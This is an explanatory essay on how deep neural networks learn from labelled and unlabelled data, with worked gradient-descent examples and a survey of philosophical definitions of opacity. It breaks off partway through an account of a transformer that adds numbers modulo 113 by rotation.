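# Why deep neural networks are hard to interpret, with and without labelled training data

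## How a deep neural network learns from labelled and unlabelled data

A deep neural network is a mathematical function that contains a very large number of adjustable numbers and passes its input through successive layers of simple calculations. People use them to recognise objects in photographs, translate text, forecast river flow and run chat assistants. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the steps that lead from input to output. For a neural network, the programmer writes a training procedure that adjusts the numbers bit by bit until the outputs fit a body of data. The adjusted numbers then determine the steps from input to output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

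People want to understand how a network works internally because tests of its outputs cover only the inputs someone thought to try, and a network that passes them may behave differently on others. Scientists also want to learn from the network itself, because one that predicts the behaviour of a river or an orbit well may contain knowledge that is of little use to them until someone can state it.

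### Units, weights and layers

The basic component of a network is the unit, or neuron. A unit receives several numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and usually adds another adjustable constant, the bias. It then passes the sum through a fixed function, the activation function, and the result is the unit's activation for that input. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, written max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum z unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) lists two smoother alternatives, the hyperbolic tangent and the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>). All three functions are nonlinear, meaning that their graphs are not straight lines. Without this nonlinearity, a network of a hundred layers could compute only what one layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted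 sum.

Units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and the output layer gives the answer. The layers in between are called hidden layers, and a "deep" network has several of them. The number of units, their arrangement and their activation functions make up the architecture. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe an architecture as a set of possible functions that have the same structure but different weights. Training picks one function from this set.

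Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then adds to the vector at every position in two steps. First, attention computes how much weight each position should give to the others (only the earlier ones in a model that generates text) and adds a blend of their information, weighted accordingly. Then a small network with one hidden layer, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), processes the vector at each position separately and adds its output. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Barez and colleagues write the total at any layer, leaving aside some rescaling, as the starting vector plus everything that attention and the MLPs have added up to that point. The model uses the final total at a position to compute a probability for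 every token that could come next.

### One training step by hand

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. In supervised training, each input comes with a label, the desired output, and the loss grows with the distance between the network's output and the label. The training procedure adjusts the weights to make the average loss over the training data small. Developers then test the network on data that was not used in training.

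The search relies on the gradient, a list with one slope for each weight. Each slope gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly while all the others stayed put. Gradient descent subtracts from every weight its own slope times a small number, the learning rate:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

A network with two weights, w and v, is enough to show the whole procedure. It has one input x, one hidden unit h = max(0, wx) and an output equal to vh. The weights start at w = 0.5 and v = 1. The training example has input x = 2 and label 3, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.1.

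In the forward pass, the network computes h = max(0, 0.5 × 2) = 1 and outputs 1 × 1 = 1. The output is 2 below the target, so the loss is ½ × 2² = 2.

The slopes are calculated by working backwards from the loss. For half the squared error, the slope of the loss with respect to the output is the output minus the label, 1 − 3 = −2, so a slightly higher output would lower the loss. Since the output is v times h, a small rise in v raises the output by h = 1 times as much, and the slope for v is −2 × 1 = −2. The weight w affects the output only through the hidden unit. A small rise in w raises h by x = 2 times as much, because the ReLU passes positive sums unchanged, and a rise in h raises the output by v = 1 times as much. The slope for w is therefore −2 × 1 × 2 = −4.

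The update changes v to 1 − 0.1 × (−2) = 1.2 and w to 0.5 − 0.1 × (−4) = 0.9. The hidden unit now gives 1.8 and the output is 2.16, so the loss falls from 2 to about 0.35. A second update brings the output to 2.98.

The backward calculation is called backpropagation. It applies the chain rule of calculus, which multiplies the slopes along a path, layer by layer from the output towards the input. This saves computation by reusing slopes. The −2 at the output was used for both weights, and in a large network every slope near the output is used for all the weights behind it. One backward pass therefore gives the slopes for all the weights. Without backpropagation, a programmer would have to nudge each weight separately and run the network again each time, which would take billions of runs per step for a model with billions of weights.

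Even here the two weights depend on each other, because the slope for w contains v and the slope for v contains w through h. Stein and Raidl describe this as feedback, in which every weight's next change depends on the current values of the others and each change alters the gradient for the next step.

*Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) notes that training is slow if the learning rate is too small, and that the weights can swing back and forth or diverge if it is too large. In the toy network, the first step with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the loss only from 2 to 1.80. With a learning rate of 1, the first step changes v to 3 and w to 4.5, so the output jumps to 27 and the loss rises to 288. The starting weights also matter. If w had started at −0.5, the ReLU would have given zero, both slopes would have been zero, and the network would have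 learned nothing from this example.

Training usually averages the gradient over a batch, a small group of examples, rather than using one example at a time. Suppose the toy network also has an example with input 1 and label 1.5. At the starting weights, the slopes for that example are −0.5 for v and −1 for w. Averaged with the −2 and −4 from before, they give −1.25 and −2.5, so one step on the batch of two moves v to 1.125 and w to 0.75. This step differs from the one either example would have produced alone. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) lists the amount of memory and the number of processors among the factors that determine batch size.

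One pass through all the training data is an epoch. The technical report *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two Swiss language models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. One late stage of training for the smaller model uses 242,688 prompts in batches of 256 and lasts exactly one epoch, which takes 948 steps. The learning rate in this stage is at most 0.000005, far below the 0.1 in the toy example. Like most current projects, Apertus uses a variant of gradient descent that keeps a running record of recent gradients and uses it to scale the step for each weight.

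### The same step without a label

Without the label, the network's target becomes its own input, which is 2. The starting weights, loss formula and learning rate stay the same.

| | Label 3 as target | Input 2 as target |
|---|---|---|
| Output before the step | 1 | 1 |
| Loss before the step | 2 | 0.5 |
| Slope for v | −2 | −1 |
| Slope for w | −4 | −2 |
| New v | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| New w | 0.9 | 0.7 |
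| Output after the step | 2.16 | 1.54 |
| Loss after the step | about 0.35 | about 0.11 |

Both columns of the table use the same update rule. The targets differ, and every other difference in the table follows from that. Training on unlabelled data is unsupervised in the broad sense that people don't supply the labels. When the target comes from the data itself, as it does here, researchers usually call the training self-supervised.

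The toy network can also succeed without learning anything useful. Once v times w equals 1, it copies every positive input perfectly and has nothing left to learn. Much of the effort in designing self-supervised training goes into choosing a target that the network cannot match by copying or by some other shortcut.

### Where the targets come from

With labelled data, the target is something people have recorded, such as the name of the animal in a photograph, the next day's flow at a river gauge, or the French version of an English sentence. For a quantity such as river flow, squared error is a natural loss. For a category, the network usually gives a probability for each possible answer, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. If that probability is 0.1, the loss is 2.3, and if it is 0.5, the loss is 0.69.

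One long-standing way to train a network without labels is to have it reconstruct its input. An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns the input into a code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the input from the code. If the code is much shorter than the input, the network cannot simply copy the input and has to exploit regularities in the data. *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026), a study of self-supervised methods, observes that rebuilding the raw input is demanding, since a picture has a great many pixels, and that it may push the network towards low-level detail at the expense of meaning. For example, a network can reach a low loss by accurately reproducing the texture of grass.

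Hiding part of the input is another way to rule out copying. BERT, a language model from 2018, learns to predict masked words in a text. The masked autoencoder does the same with patches of an image. Its encoder processes only the visible patches, and a lighter decoder fills in the rest. Its developers found that they had to hide about 75% of the image, according to the review *Machine Learning* (2025). This may be because neighbouring patches resemble each other, so blending the surrounding patches would be nearly enough if only a few were missing.

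In next-token prediction, a model receives the beginning of a text and gives probabilities for the token that follows. The correct answer is the next token in the text, so a page of a thousand tokens yields about a thousand training targets without human annotation. The method also works on images and sound. Xu and colleagues convert these into codes from a fixed list, 131,072 codes for images and 4,096 for audio, and in the first stage of training their models predict the next code just as they predict the next text token. In that stage they could use pictures without captions and recordings without transcripts.

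A network can also learn by matching two views of one image, without having to predict any part of the input. The two views are altered versions of the image, made for instance by cropping it at random and changing its colours. The network turns each view into a vector, and training pulls the two vectors together while pushing them away from the vectors of other images. *Contributions to Label-Efficient Learning in Computer Vision and Remote Sensing* (2025) describes this scheme and its best-known form, from 2020. If training only rewarded agreement, the network could score perfectly by giving every image the same vector. Pushing the vectors of different images apart prevents this collapse. The survey *Lifelong Representations* (2026) describes methods that prevent it without using other images. In these methods, two copies of the network process the two views, and training adjusts only one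 copy to match the other.

Designers can also combine these targets. *Sapiens2* (2026) presents a vision model whose loss adds the error on masked patches to a term for agreement between views. For the agreement term, a "student" network learns to match a "teacher" with the same architecture, and the teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's.

Training on unlabelled data still involves human choices. Someone decides how much of the image to hide and which alterations count as harmless. If the two views of an image differ in colour, training pushes the network towards a vector that ignores colour, which is fine for recognising dogs but probably bad for judging whether fruit is ripe.

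### How a language model passes through several kinds of training

A current language model goes through most of this in sequence, and each stage starts from the weights the previous stage produced. Apertus is a convenient example because its makers publish the data and settings as well as the weights. They are a group of Swiss public institutions led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre.

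In the first stage, pretraining, the model is trained to predict the next token. Apertus 1.0 started from scratch and trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than a thousand languages. For version 1.5, Xu and colleagues continued from those weights with roughly 4 trillion more tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger one. They first trained the models to predict image and audio codes as well as text, then computed the loss on text tokens alone. The finished models therefore accept images and audio but produce only text.

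A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with another question. The next stage, supervised finetuning, therefore trains it on example conversations in which an assistant gives good answers. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the tokens now come from answers that somebody selected as worth imitating.

Humans wrote only some of the text examples in the Apertus mixture, unlike those in textbook accounts. Of its 3,707,851 text examples, 7,028 come from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote. Other language models produced much of the rest, including many of the worked solutions to mathematics problems. Xu and colleagues also used an earlier version of the 8-billion-weight model to decide which problems would come with worked reasoning. The model tried each of a large set of problems with checkable answers eight times. Problems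 that it solved at least once went into the mixture without worked reasoning, and problems that it failed all eight times went in with verified reasoning.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer and receives a score, or reward, for it. There are no labels for the correct token at each point, and a score of "right" or "wrong" has no slope that backpropagation could use. The training algorithm therefore adjusts the probabilities of answers. Roughly, it compares several answers to the same prompt, raises the probability of those that scored above the average and lowers the probability of the others. Gradient descent can do this because the probabilities depend smoothly on the model's weights.

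The score can come indirectly from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and that model scores the language model's output. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions hired workers who help with "preference selection". It also describes a training sequence broadly similar to the Swiss one, with pretraining on web pages, other datasets and text from other models, followed by further training towards the values in a published constitution.

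Developers often skip the reward model when a computer can check the answer. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a learned reward model is noisy, and that its noise could dominate the gradient. Apertus was also trained without a reward model at this stage. A program compares mathematical answers with known solutions, other programs check whether a reply follows instructions about its form, and code is rewarded only if it passes every test. The 8-billion-weight model had 480 steps of this training, with about a million attempted answers.

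The next stage, the one with 948 steps, uses preferences again. For each prompt, the smaller model produces 12 answers, and a different language model rates how helpful each one is. The best and worst answers form a pair, and the update raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse, with a penalty for moving too far from the weights at the start of the stage. This method, direct preference optimisation, was designed for human judgements, but here a model supplies them. Whether to call this labelled training is partly a matter of taste, because there is a kind of label but no person wrote it.

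A last, very short stage trains the smaller model to follow the Apertus charter, a document that describes how the models should behave. A judge model receives one of the smaller model's answers along with the charter and writes feedback. The procedure then computes the probabilities the smaller model would give to the tokens of its answer if its input included that feedback, and trains the model to give those same probabilities without the feedback.

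### What the designer sets and what training produces

The designer specifies the architecture, the data, the loss and the update rule, along with settings such as the learning rate, the batch size and the random distribution that supplies the starting weights. The order of the data also has an effect. None of this is obscure. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), a philosophical paper on the use of AI in mathematics, points out that students in a first course often have to program backpropagation themselves.

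The designer does not specify what the weights will compute. In the toy network, one step towards the label 3 produced the weights 1.2 and 0.9. Nobody chose those values, but anyone can see that the network now multiplies a positive input by 1.08 and turns a negative one into zero. The weights of Apertus are just as open to inspection, but nobody can give a similar description of what they compute. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result of ordinary training as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) attributes the problem to training itself, where the network's algorithm forms without anyone writing it, so the network's makers cannot know which algorithm they have.

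The Apertus report describes several small surprises of this sort. One collection of image captions still contained fragments of the instructions given to the earlier model that wrote them, and the pretrained Apertus model sometimes reproduced those instructions when given an unrelated picture. Xu and colleagues found this by reading samples of the output, after their aggregate checks had missed it. They also had to abandon their first attempt at the 8-billion-weight model because the learning rate was too high and a large part of the English text, mathematics and code was missing from the data. The loss on text eventually recovered, but the scores on tests of ability did not. In a more welcome surprise, scores in the model's "thinking" mode, in which it produces a line of reasoning before its answer, rose by 4.2 points after a preference stage run entirely with that mode switched off.

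## What it means to call a network opaque

The weights of Apertus are public, and a program can print every multiplication and addition the model performs on a given question. Each of these steps is simple enough to check by hand. In that sense nothing about the network is hidden, but someone who read the full printout would still not know why the model gave that answer.

Part of the difficulty is time. Reading out the smaller model's 8 billion weights at one per second, without sleeping, would take a person about 250 years. But more time would not be enough. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and someone would still have to find the turbulence and the temperature in it. Creel, in *Transparency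 in Complex Computational Systems*, similarly argues that a reader who had checked every line of a long program might still not understand how the steps interact or how much each one contributed to the result.

"Opacity" is the usual word for this difficulty, but writers also use it for trade secrets, missing training records and internal variables that match no human concept. An argument about one of these may not hold for another.

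### Humphreys's definition and its critics

Humphreys, a philosopher of science, defined epistemic opacity with computer simulations in mind. By his definition, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the parts that matter for knowing or justifying the result. It is essentially epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to ever know them all. A proof that is opaque to a student on Monday may be clear by Friday, but most large simulations are essentially opaque to everyone because no human can examine every step.

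In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) finds this unclear in two ways. First, knowing an element could mean knowing that it exists, what it does, or whether its result is correct. Second, it is unclear which elements are relevant. If they are large, such as the state of the simulated climate at a certain date, there are few enough for a scientist to know something about each. Nobody can know them all if they are single additions, but it is doubtful that anybody needs to. The same choice arises for a network, which we could divide into layers or into billions of multiplications.

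Two other philosophers, Durán and Formanek, proposed a revised definition, under which a computation is opaque if nobody can check by hand that it is correct. Beisbart considers this too narrow, and it misses the main worry about networks, because hardly anyone doubts that the computer multiplies correctly. He proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Under this definition, a complete list of a network's steps would not remove its opacity without an explanation of its outcomes.

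Most accounts, including these, trace opacity to some human limitation. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from such limitations. If he is right, more skill or a better memory would not always help.

### What exactly is missing

Jenna Burrell, whose work many later writers build on, describes three forms of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company or a state withholds how a system works. The second is technical illiteracy, where the information is available but the reader lacks the training to follow it. The third is a mismatch between optimisation over a huge number of dimensions and the scale and style of human reasoning. Only the third applies to the makers of Apertus.

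Creel sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or illiteracy and divides the rest by level of description. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Scientists can know the algorithm without knowing everything the code does. Those on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, implemented the same model in two standard software packages, compared the results and found coding errors that the field had not noticed. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when a program ran on a particular machine with particular data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope carried by a balloon, and nobody could find that fault by reading the algorithm or the code.

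Creel argues that people can know how a deep network's code works and can trace a given image through its layers. But they lack functional transparency, because they do not know how the learned algorithm arrives at its classification. Her term also covers the learning algorithm, which is awkward here because textbooks describe that algorithm.

Facchini and Termine argue in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* that a model's opacity depends on who uses it and for what, rather than being a fixed property of the system. Some neuroscientists who study vision regard deep networks as more transparent than rule-based models, because a network can show how a somewhat brain-like architecture might carry out the processes involved. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find a network and a short list of rules equally opaque, because neither reveals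 the mechanism.

They distinguish three forms of opacity. Access opacity is a limited ability to find the parts of a system that matter for explaining, predicting and controlling it, and to work out what those parts do. It can affect the training data, the training procedure or the learned model. Link opacity is a lack of information about the thing being modelled, which hinders our understanding of nature. Semantic opacity occurs when people cannot give meaning to a system's information because of the format in which the system stores and processes it. Unlike the symbols in a rule-based system, which stand for things in the world, a network's weights have no standard interpretation beyond their role in keeping the error small.

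In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) sets aside code and hardware and distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if human experts cannot, on inspection, say why in general it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they cannot, on inspection, say how in general the training data produced its weights. A doctor can defend a cancer diagnosis in two corresponding ways: by pointing to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour, or by recalling earlier patients with the same symptoms who had cancer.

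In these definitions, the word "experts" rules out opacity that is due only to a lack of technical knowledge. "On inspection" leaves open that months of experiments might explain a network nobody can explain by looking at it. The meaning of "in general" is less clear, and how the definitions apply to the large decision tree discussed below depends on it.

The philosopher Florian Boge draws a related distinction between how-opacity, which concerns the way a network changes its function in response to data, and what-opacity, which concerns what it has learned. Physicists who train a network to sort particle collisions may know the update rule perfectly but not know which property of the collisions the network uses. Søgaard considers his own distinction only loosely related to Boge's. Boge holds that what-opacity is unique to deep networks, whereas people commonly attribute inference-opacity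 to other learned models too.

The vocabulary is easier to follow if we sort it by the question that someone cannot answer. Terms in the same row overlap in meaning but are not exact synonyms.

| Unanswered question | Terms |
|---|---|
| How did the data produce these weights? | training-opacity, how-opacity |
| Why does this input lead to this output? | inference-opacity, functional opacity, access opacity of the learned model |
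| What do the internal quantities stand for? | semantic opacity |
| What in the data did the network pick up? | what-opacity |
| How does the code carry out the algorithm? | structural opacity |
| What happened in this run on this machine? | run opacity |
| What can people learn from the model about the thing it models? | link opacity |

### A tree with a million branches

A decision tree is a nested series of if-else questions that an algorithm derives from data. In Søgaard's small example, the tree puts red cylinders and blue boxes in one class, and red boxes and blue cylinders in the other. Most people can understand this tree at a glance, but he argues that most would be lost in one with thousands or millions of questions.

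A decision tree that splits evenly can have a million end points and still reach each of them in twenty yes-or-no questions, because 2<sup>20</sup> is slightly more than a million. If a bank used such a tree for loans, a clerk could tell any refused customer the twenty answers that led to the refusal. Experts could explain every output this way, but none of them could state the policy that the tree applies to customers as a whole.

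Whether this tree is inference-opaque depends on what "in general" means. Creel's argument about tracing supports the stricter reading. She holds that someone could follow every path through a program and still not know how its parts work together. That seems right for most purposes, since a regulator who wants to know how the bank treats young applicants would learn little from one refusal. But the clerk has something the makers of Apertus lack, and Beisbart's idea of degrees expresses this difference well.

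The tree is not semantically opaque, because each question is about a named property, such as income. It is not training-opaque either. Standard tree algorithms choose the questions from statistics of the whole dataset, so the order of the examples makes no difference, and a person can recompute any one choice.

### A network drawn by chance

After one training step, the toy network in the previous section had the weights 1.2 and 0.9. Someone who ignored the training data and drew each weight at random from the 41 values between −2 and 2 in steps of 0.1 would get that pair about once in 1,700 tries.

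Søgaard makes the same argument for networks of any size. Training begins from random weights, and these have a tiny but nonzero probability of being identical to the weights of a fully trained network. The two networks would perform the same steps on every input, so they would be equally inference-opaque. Only one of them would have been trained, so inference-opacity cannot depend on training history.

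Training-opacity is a lack of knowledge about how data produced a network's weights, so it does not apply to the chance-drawn network, whose weights did not come from data. Taken literally, what-opacity does not apply either, because this network has learned nothing, although it computes everything its trained twin computes. Semantic opacity does apply, at least on Facchini and Termine's account, because people have the same trouble attaching a meaning to the internal numbers wherever those numbers came from.

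### Clear arithmetic with nameless variables

In *Position*, De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) call a model semantically opaque when people cannot express its steps in the meaningful variables and patterns of inference that experts in the field use. They give the example of an engineer who monitors industrial equipment with a deep model that predicts failures from a sequence of temperatures. The engineer thinks in terms of overheating (a temperature above a critical threshold), thermal stress (cumulative exposure to heat) and degradation (the resulting wear), but the model's hidden states need not correspond to any of these. De Felice and colleagues contrast semantic opacity with "structural" opacity, meaning difficulty in understanding the model's mathematics. Creel uses "structural opacity" differently, for a kind of opacity that concerns code.

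A model can have very simple mathematics and still be semantically opaque. Suppose a model predicts equipment failure using two internal numbers that it updates every hour. The first becomes 0.9 times its old value plus 0.2 times the old value of the second. The second becomes half its old value plus the number of degrees by which the equipment is too hot. The model predicts a failure when the first number passes 5. An engineer can do this calculation on paper, but neither number represents overheating, stress or wear.

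The engineer can still explain each warning in terms of the inputs. Because every step is linear, the first number is a weighted sum of past temperatures. One hour at one degree too hot adds 0.2 to it two hours later, 0.28 after three hours, about 0.30 after four, and less from then on. The inputs have a clear meaning, so the model is hardly inference-opaque, but its internal variables remain semantically opaque. If the engineer knows that a sensor is faulty or that someone has replaced a worn part, there is no corresponding variable, such as "wear", to correct.

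The reverse happens when a model has variables for temperature, thermal stress and degradation but connects them through a dense neural network. The engineer can read each value but cannot see how one affected another. De Felice and colleagues therefore argue that both the variables and the relations between them must match the way experts reason. In their view, a transparent mechanism is not sufficient for interpretability, and simple mechanisms are enough only when the inputs are already the relevant concepts. This demanding standard suits the engineer better than a programmer looking for a bug, who may need only the arithmetic.

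Inference-opacity, training-opacity and semantic opacity are therefore independent of one another, and together they cover most of what people find puzzling about trained networks. Access opacity is less useful here because it includes secrets that a company could publish, and structural and run opacity are also less useful because they affect all kinds of software.

### Whether people are any more transparent

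Søgaard also asks what networks are opaque compared with. In his example, a doctor called Mary has seen many patients with sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep, and by coincidence all of them had bushy eyebrows. A new patient, Eric, also has bushy eyebrows and reports shallow, infrequent breathing at night. Mary diagnoses sleep apnoea, but Eric noticed her looking at his eyebrows and complains to the health authorities, who have to decide whether the eyebrows influenced her diagnosis.

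They have little evidence to work with. Mary may be unaware of the bias, and psychologists have found that people's reports about their own reasons can be unreliable. She has probably forgotten many of the patients who shaped her judgement, and nobody recorded the order in which she saw them. With a network, investigators can print the whole calculation, and the developers could have kept a complete record of training. Søgaard concludes that networks have obvious advantages over humans in transparency. He accepts that people may still be preferable for other reasons, such as more robust performance or the dignity of the patient.

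The comparison with Mary undermines the idea that handing a decision to a person makes it transparent, but it is a much weaker excuse for opaque machines. Søgaard remarks that an account of Mary's decision in terms of billions of neurons would be an explanation but not a useful one, and a printout of billions of weights has the same defect. The network's practical advantage is that investigators can experiment on it. They can alter only the eyebrows in Eric's photograph and run exactly the same network again, whereas Mary would remember the first consultation.

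Mary's reasoning is less semantically opaque than a neural network's. When the authorities question her, she will talk about breathing, sleep and symptoms. Her account may be wrong, but another doctor can understand it and compare it with Eric's records. A hidden unit has no such description until someone has worked out what it responds to.

The comparison also depends on what the network replaces. Søgaard says that opacity matters in practice only if there is a transparent alternative, and that the alternative is often a human being. In hydrology, the alternative may be equations for rainfall, soil water and river flow, each with a stated physical meaning. A hydrologist deciding whether to replace those equations with a network has to compare the two, and Mary's eyebrow problem has no bearing on that choice.

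## Whether size alone makes a network opaque

A trained network differs from a small decision tree in many ways, and people have blamed nearly all of them for its opacity. Søgaard examines five of these differences. Networks are large, nonlinear and continuous (they pass along numbers of any value instead of choosing among a few symbols). They are also instrumental, his word for relying on internal variables that have no assigned meaning, and they are trained incrementally, on small batches of examples in some order. He concludes that, of the five, only size is enough to make a model inference-opaque, and he adds a bold conjecture that no small model is inference-opaque.

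If size alone makes a network opaque, giving it simpler units or coarser weights will not make it understandable. Researchers would have to make the network much smaller or describe it much more briefly.

### Adding one property at a time

Søgaard tests whether a property causes opacity by adding it to a transparent model and checking whether the model becomes opaque. He rejects the reverse test, removing the property from an opaque model to see whether the opacity disappears, because there may be several causes. A book with a difficult subject and very long sentences is still hard to read after an editor shortens the sentences. He starts with a small decision tree and a small Naive Bayes classifier, which counts how often each word occurs in, say, positive and negative reviews and combines the resulting probabilities as if the words were independent.

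Søgaard begins with size. If a 50-word review contains four positive words and two negative ones, "these four outweigh those two" is a fair explanation of the verdict. A 100-word review might have eight against four. As reviews get longer, the list of words that matter becomes too long for a reader to hold in short-term memory, and Søgaard then counts the model as inference-opaque. It does not become training-opaque, because each weight still comes from a simple count.

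Continuous values do not make a model opaque by themselves, since Naive Bayes works with probabilities and a small Naive Bayes model is easy to follow. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports an experiment on transformers whose weights could take only two or three values. They learned much the same algorithm for a simple arithmetic task as ordinary transformers did, and were no easier to interpret. By Søgaard's reasoning, this does not rule out continuity as a cause, because the other possible causes were still present, but it does suggest that restricting weights to a few values is not enough to make a transformer easy to interpret.

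Small decision trees are nonlinear and transparent, so nonlinearity alone does not make a model opaque. Søgaard also chains two rules. The first turns x into 3x + 4 if x is above 30 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The second takes the result, y, and turns it into 4y + 3 if y is above 15 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. With a little work, a reader can see that inputs up to 15 stay the same, inputs above 15 and up to 30 become 4x + 3, and larger ones become 12x + 19.

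The test of instrumentality is less convincing. Søgaard compares a hidden unit with mass, which scientists use as shorthand for volume times density, and says that a small tree with a question about mass is still transparent. But mass has a name, a unit of measurement and a place in many other explanations. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that a network's weights may have no meaning and so cannot represent anything in the world. A fairer test would add unnamed variables. The equipment-failure model in the previous section has two such variables and is hardly inference-opaque, so Søgaard's conclusion seems right, although the model is semantically opaque.

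The chance-drawn network already ruled out incremental training as a cause of inference-opacity, although Søgaard does hold it responsible for training-opacity.

### Harmless properties in combination

Testing the properties one at a time could miss two that cause opacity only in combination. Søgaard replies that some networks lack one or more of the five properties and are still opaque. He also points to online random forests, collections of decision trees that an algorithm updates as data arrive. These forests are instrumental and incremental, yet small ones are transparent. He has found no small model in the literature that is inference-opaque.

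A mathematical result further challenges his view. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as interpretable if a computer can explain its decisions efficiently, in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. One kind of explanation is a sufficient reason, a set of inputs whose values guarantee the output whatever the other inputs are. Income and debts are a sufficient reason for refusing a loan if no change to the applicant's other answers could have reversed the decision.

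For a single linear model, it is easy to check whether fixing some of the inputs guarantees the decision. The sign of each weight shows which value of an input would do most to reverse the decision, so a program can set every free input to that value and check whether the decision changes. It is also easy to find the smallest sufficient reason, which is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the decision. Bassan and colleagues prove that both tasks become intractable with only two linear models voting on the answer. A value that counts against the decision in one model may support it in the other, so the program can no longer choose the value of each input separately.

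A weighted sum and a vote are each easy to explain alone, but combining them can make explanation intractable. This is not a counterexample to Søgaard, because intractability describes how fast the work grows as the problem gets larger. With ten yes-or-no inputs, a computer can try all 1,024 cases in an instant. But size alone does not create the difficulty, since these two tasks stay efficient for a single linear model with any number of inputs. The type of model also matters. Bassan and colleagues show that several kinds of explanation remain efficient for a handful of decision trees but become intractable for a large number of trees, even when each tree is tiny.

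These results are about computing time, whereas Søgaard is concerned with human memory. A computer might quickly find the smallest sufficient reason for a decision, but that reason might contain a thousand items.

### What counts as size

Søgaard answers the objection that a hundred chained rules are hard to follow by saying that the difficulty comes from the length of the chain, which is a form of size. He gives the same answer about a hidden unit that mixes a thousand inputs. Each reply is reasonable, but "size" now refers to the number of weights, the number of steps and the number of inputs to one variable. If the term is this broad, no model can count as both small and opaque, because whatever makes a model opaque will count as size.

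A network with two hidden units shows how much depends on the measure. It computes 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and then falls back to 0 as x reaches 1. If a program feeds the output back in as the next input, so that the network runs twenty times, the final result is a zigzag with 2<sup>20</sup> straight pieces, slightly more than a million. Shifting x by less than a millionth can move the result from 0 to 1. This network is tiny if we count weights and enormous if we count pieces. (It is not a clear case of opacity in any event, because a mathematician can describe it as folding a strip of paper in half twenty times.)

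The conjecture that size alone makes a network opaque is testable only if someone chooses a measure of size beforehand, and the number of weights is the natural choice. An analogous measure for software is the number of lines, and engineers successfully maintain programs with millions of them. They can do so because programmers divide the code into functions, each with a name, a stated job and a few inputs. An engineer who repairs the code that prints invoices can assume the tax calculation is correct without reading it.

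Suppose a tool now strips out the program's names, merges its functions and scatters their instructions, without changing what the program does. The program is about as long as before, but the same repair might take weeks. A trained network is more like the scrambled program. Nobody named its hidden units, and in an ordinary dense layer every unit receives a number from every unit in the layer below.

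Søgaard could answer that nobody understands all of a large program at once, and that engineers cope by looking at a small part at a time. That is probably right, but it changes the claim. The amount a person must keep in mind to answer a particular question is now what has to be small, and that amount depends on names and separable parts as well as on length.

### A network that adds by rotation

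The small network that most challenges the conjecture is one whose workings researchers have largely decoded. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. Each number from 0 to 112 enters the network as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 8 comes after 7. Based on its layer sizes, the network has about 227,000 weights, or roughly 18 for each of the 12,769 possible sums. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the sums and tested it on the rest.

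The trained network turns addition into rotation. Imagine a dial with 113 marks, on which raising a number by one turns the pointer 14 marks. The number 100 then lands on mark 44 (1,400 marks, less twelve full turns), and 20 lands on mark 54. The network adds them in four steps:

1. The embedding, which turns each symbol into a vector, supplies the cosine and sine of each number's angle. These are −0.768 and 0.640 for 100, and −0.990 and 0.139 for 20.
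2. Attention and the MLP combine them into the cosine and sine of the two angles added together, which is mark 98. The rule for the cosine is cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, and here it gives 0.761 − 0.089 = 0.672.
3. For every possible answer, the output weights compute the cosine of the angle between mark 98 and that answer's own mark. The number 7 is on mark 98, because 14 × 7 = 98, so it scores 1, the maximum.
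4. The network repeats all this on dials with other step sizes and adds up the scores.

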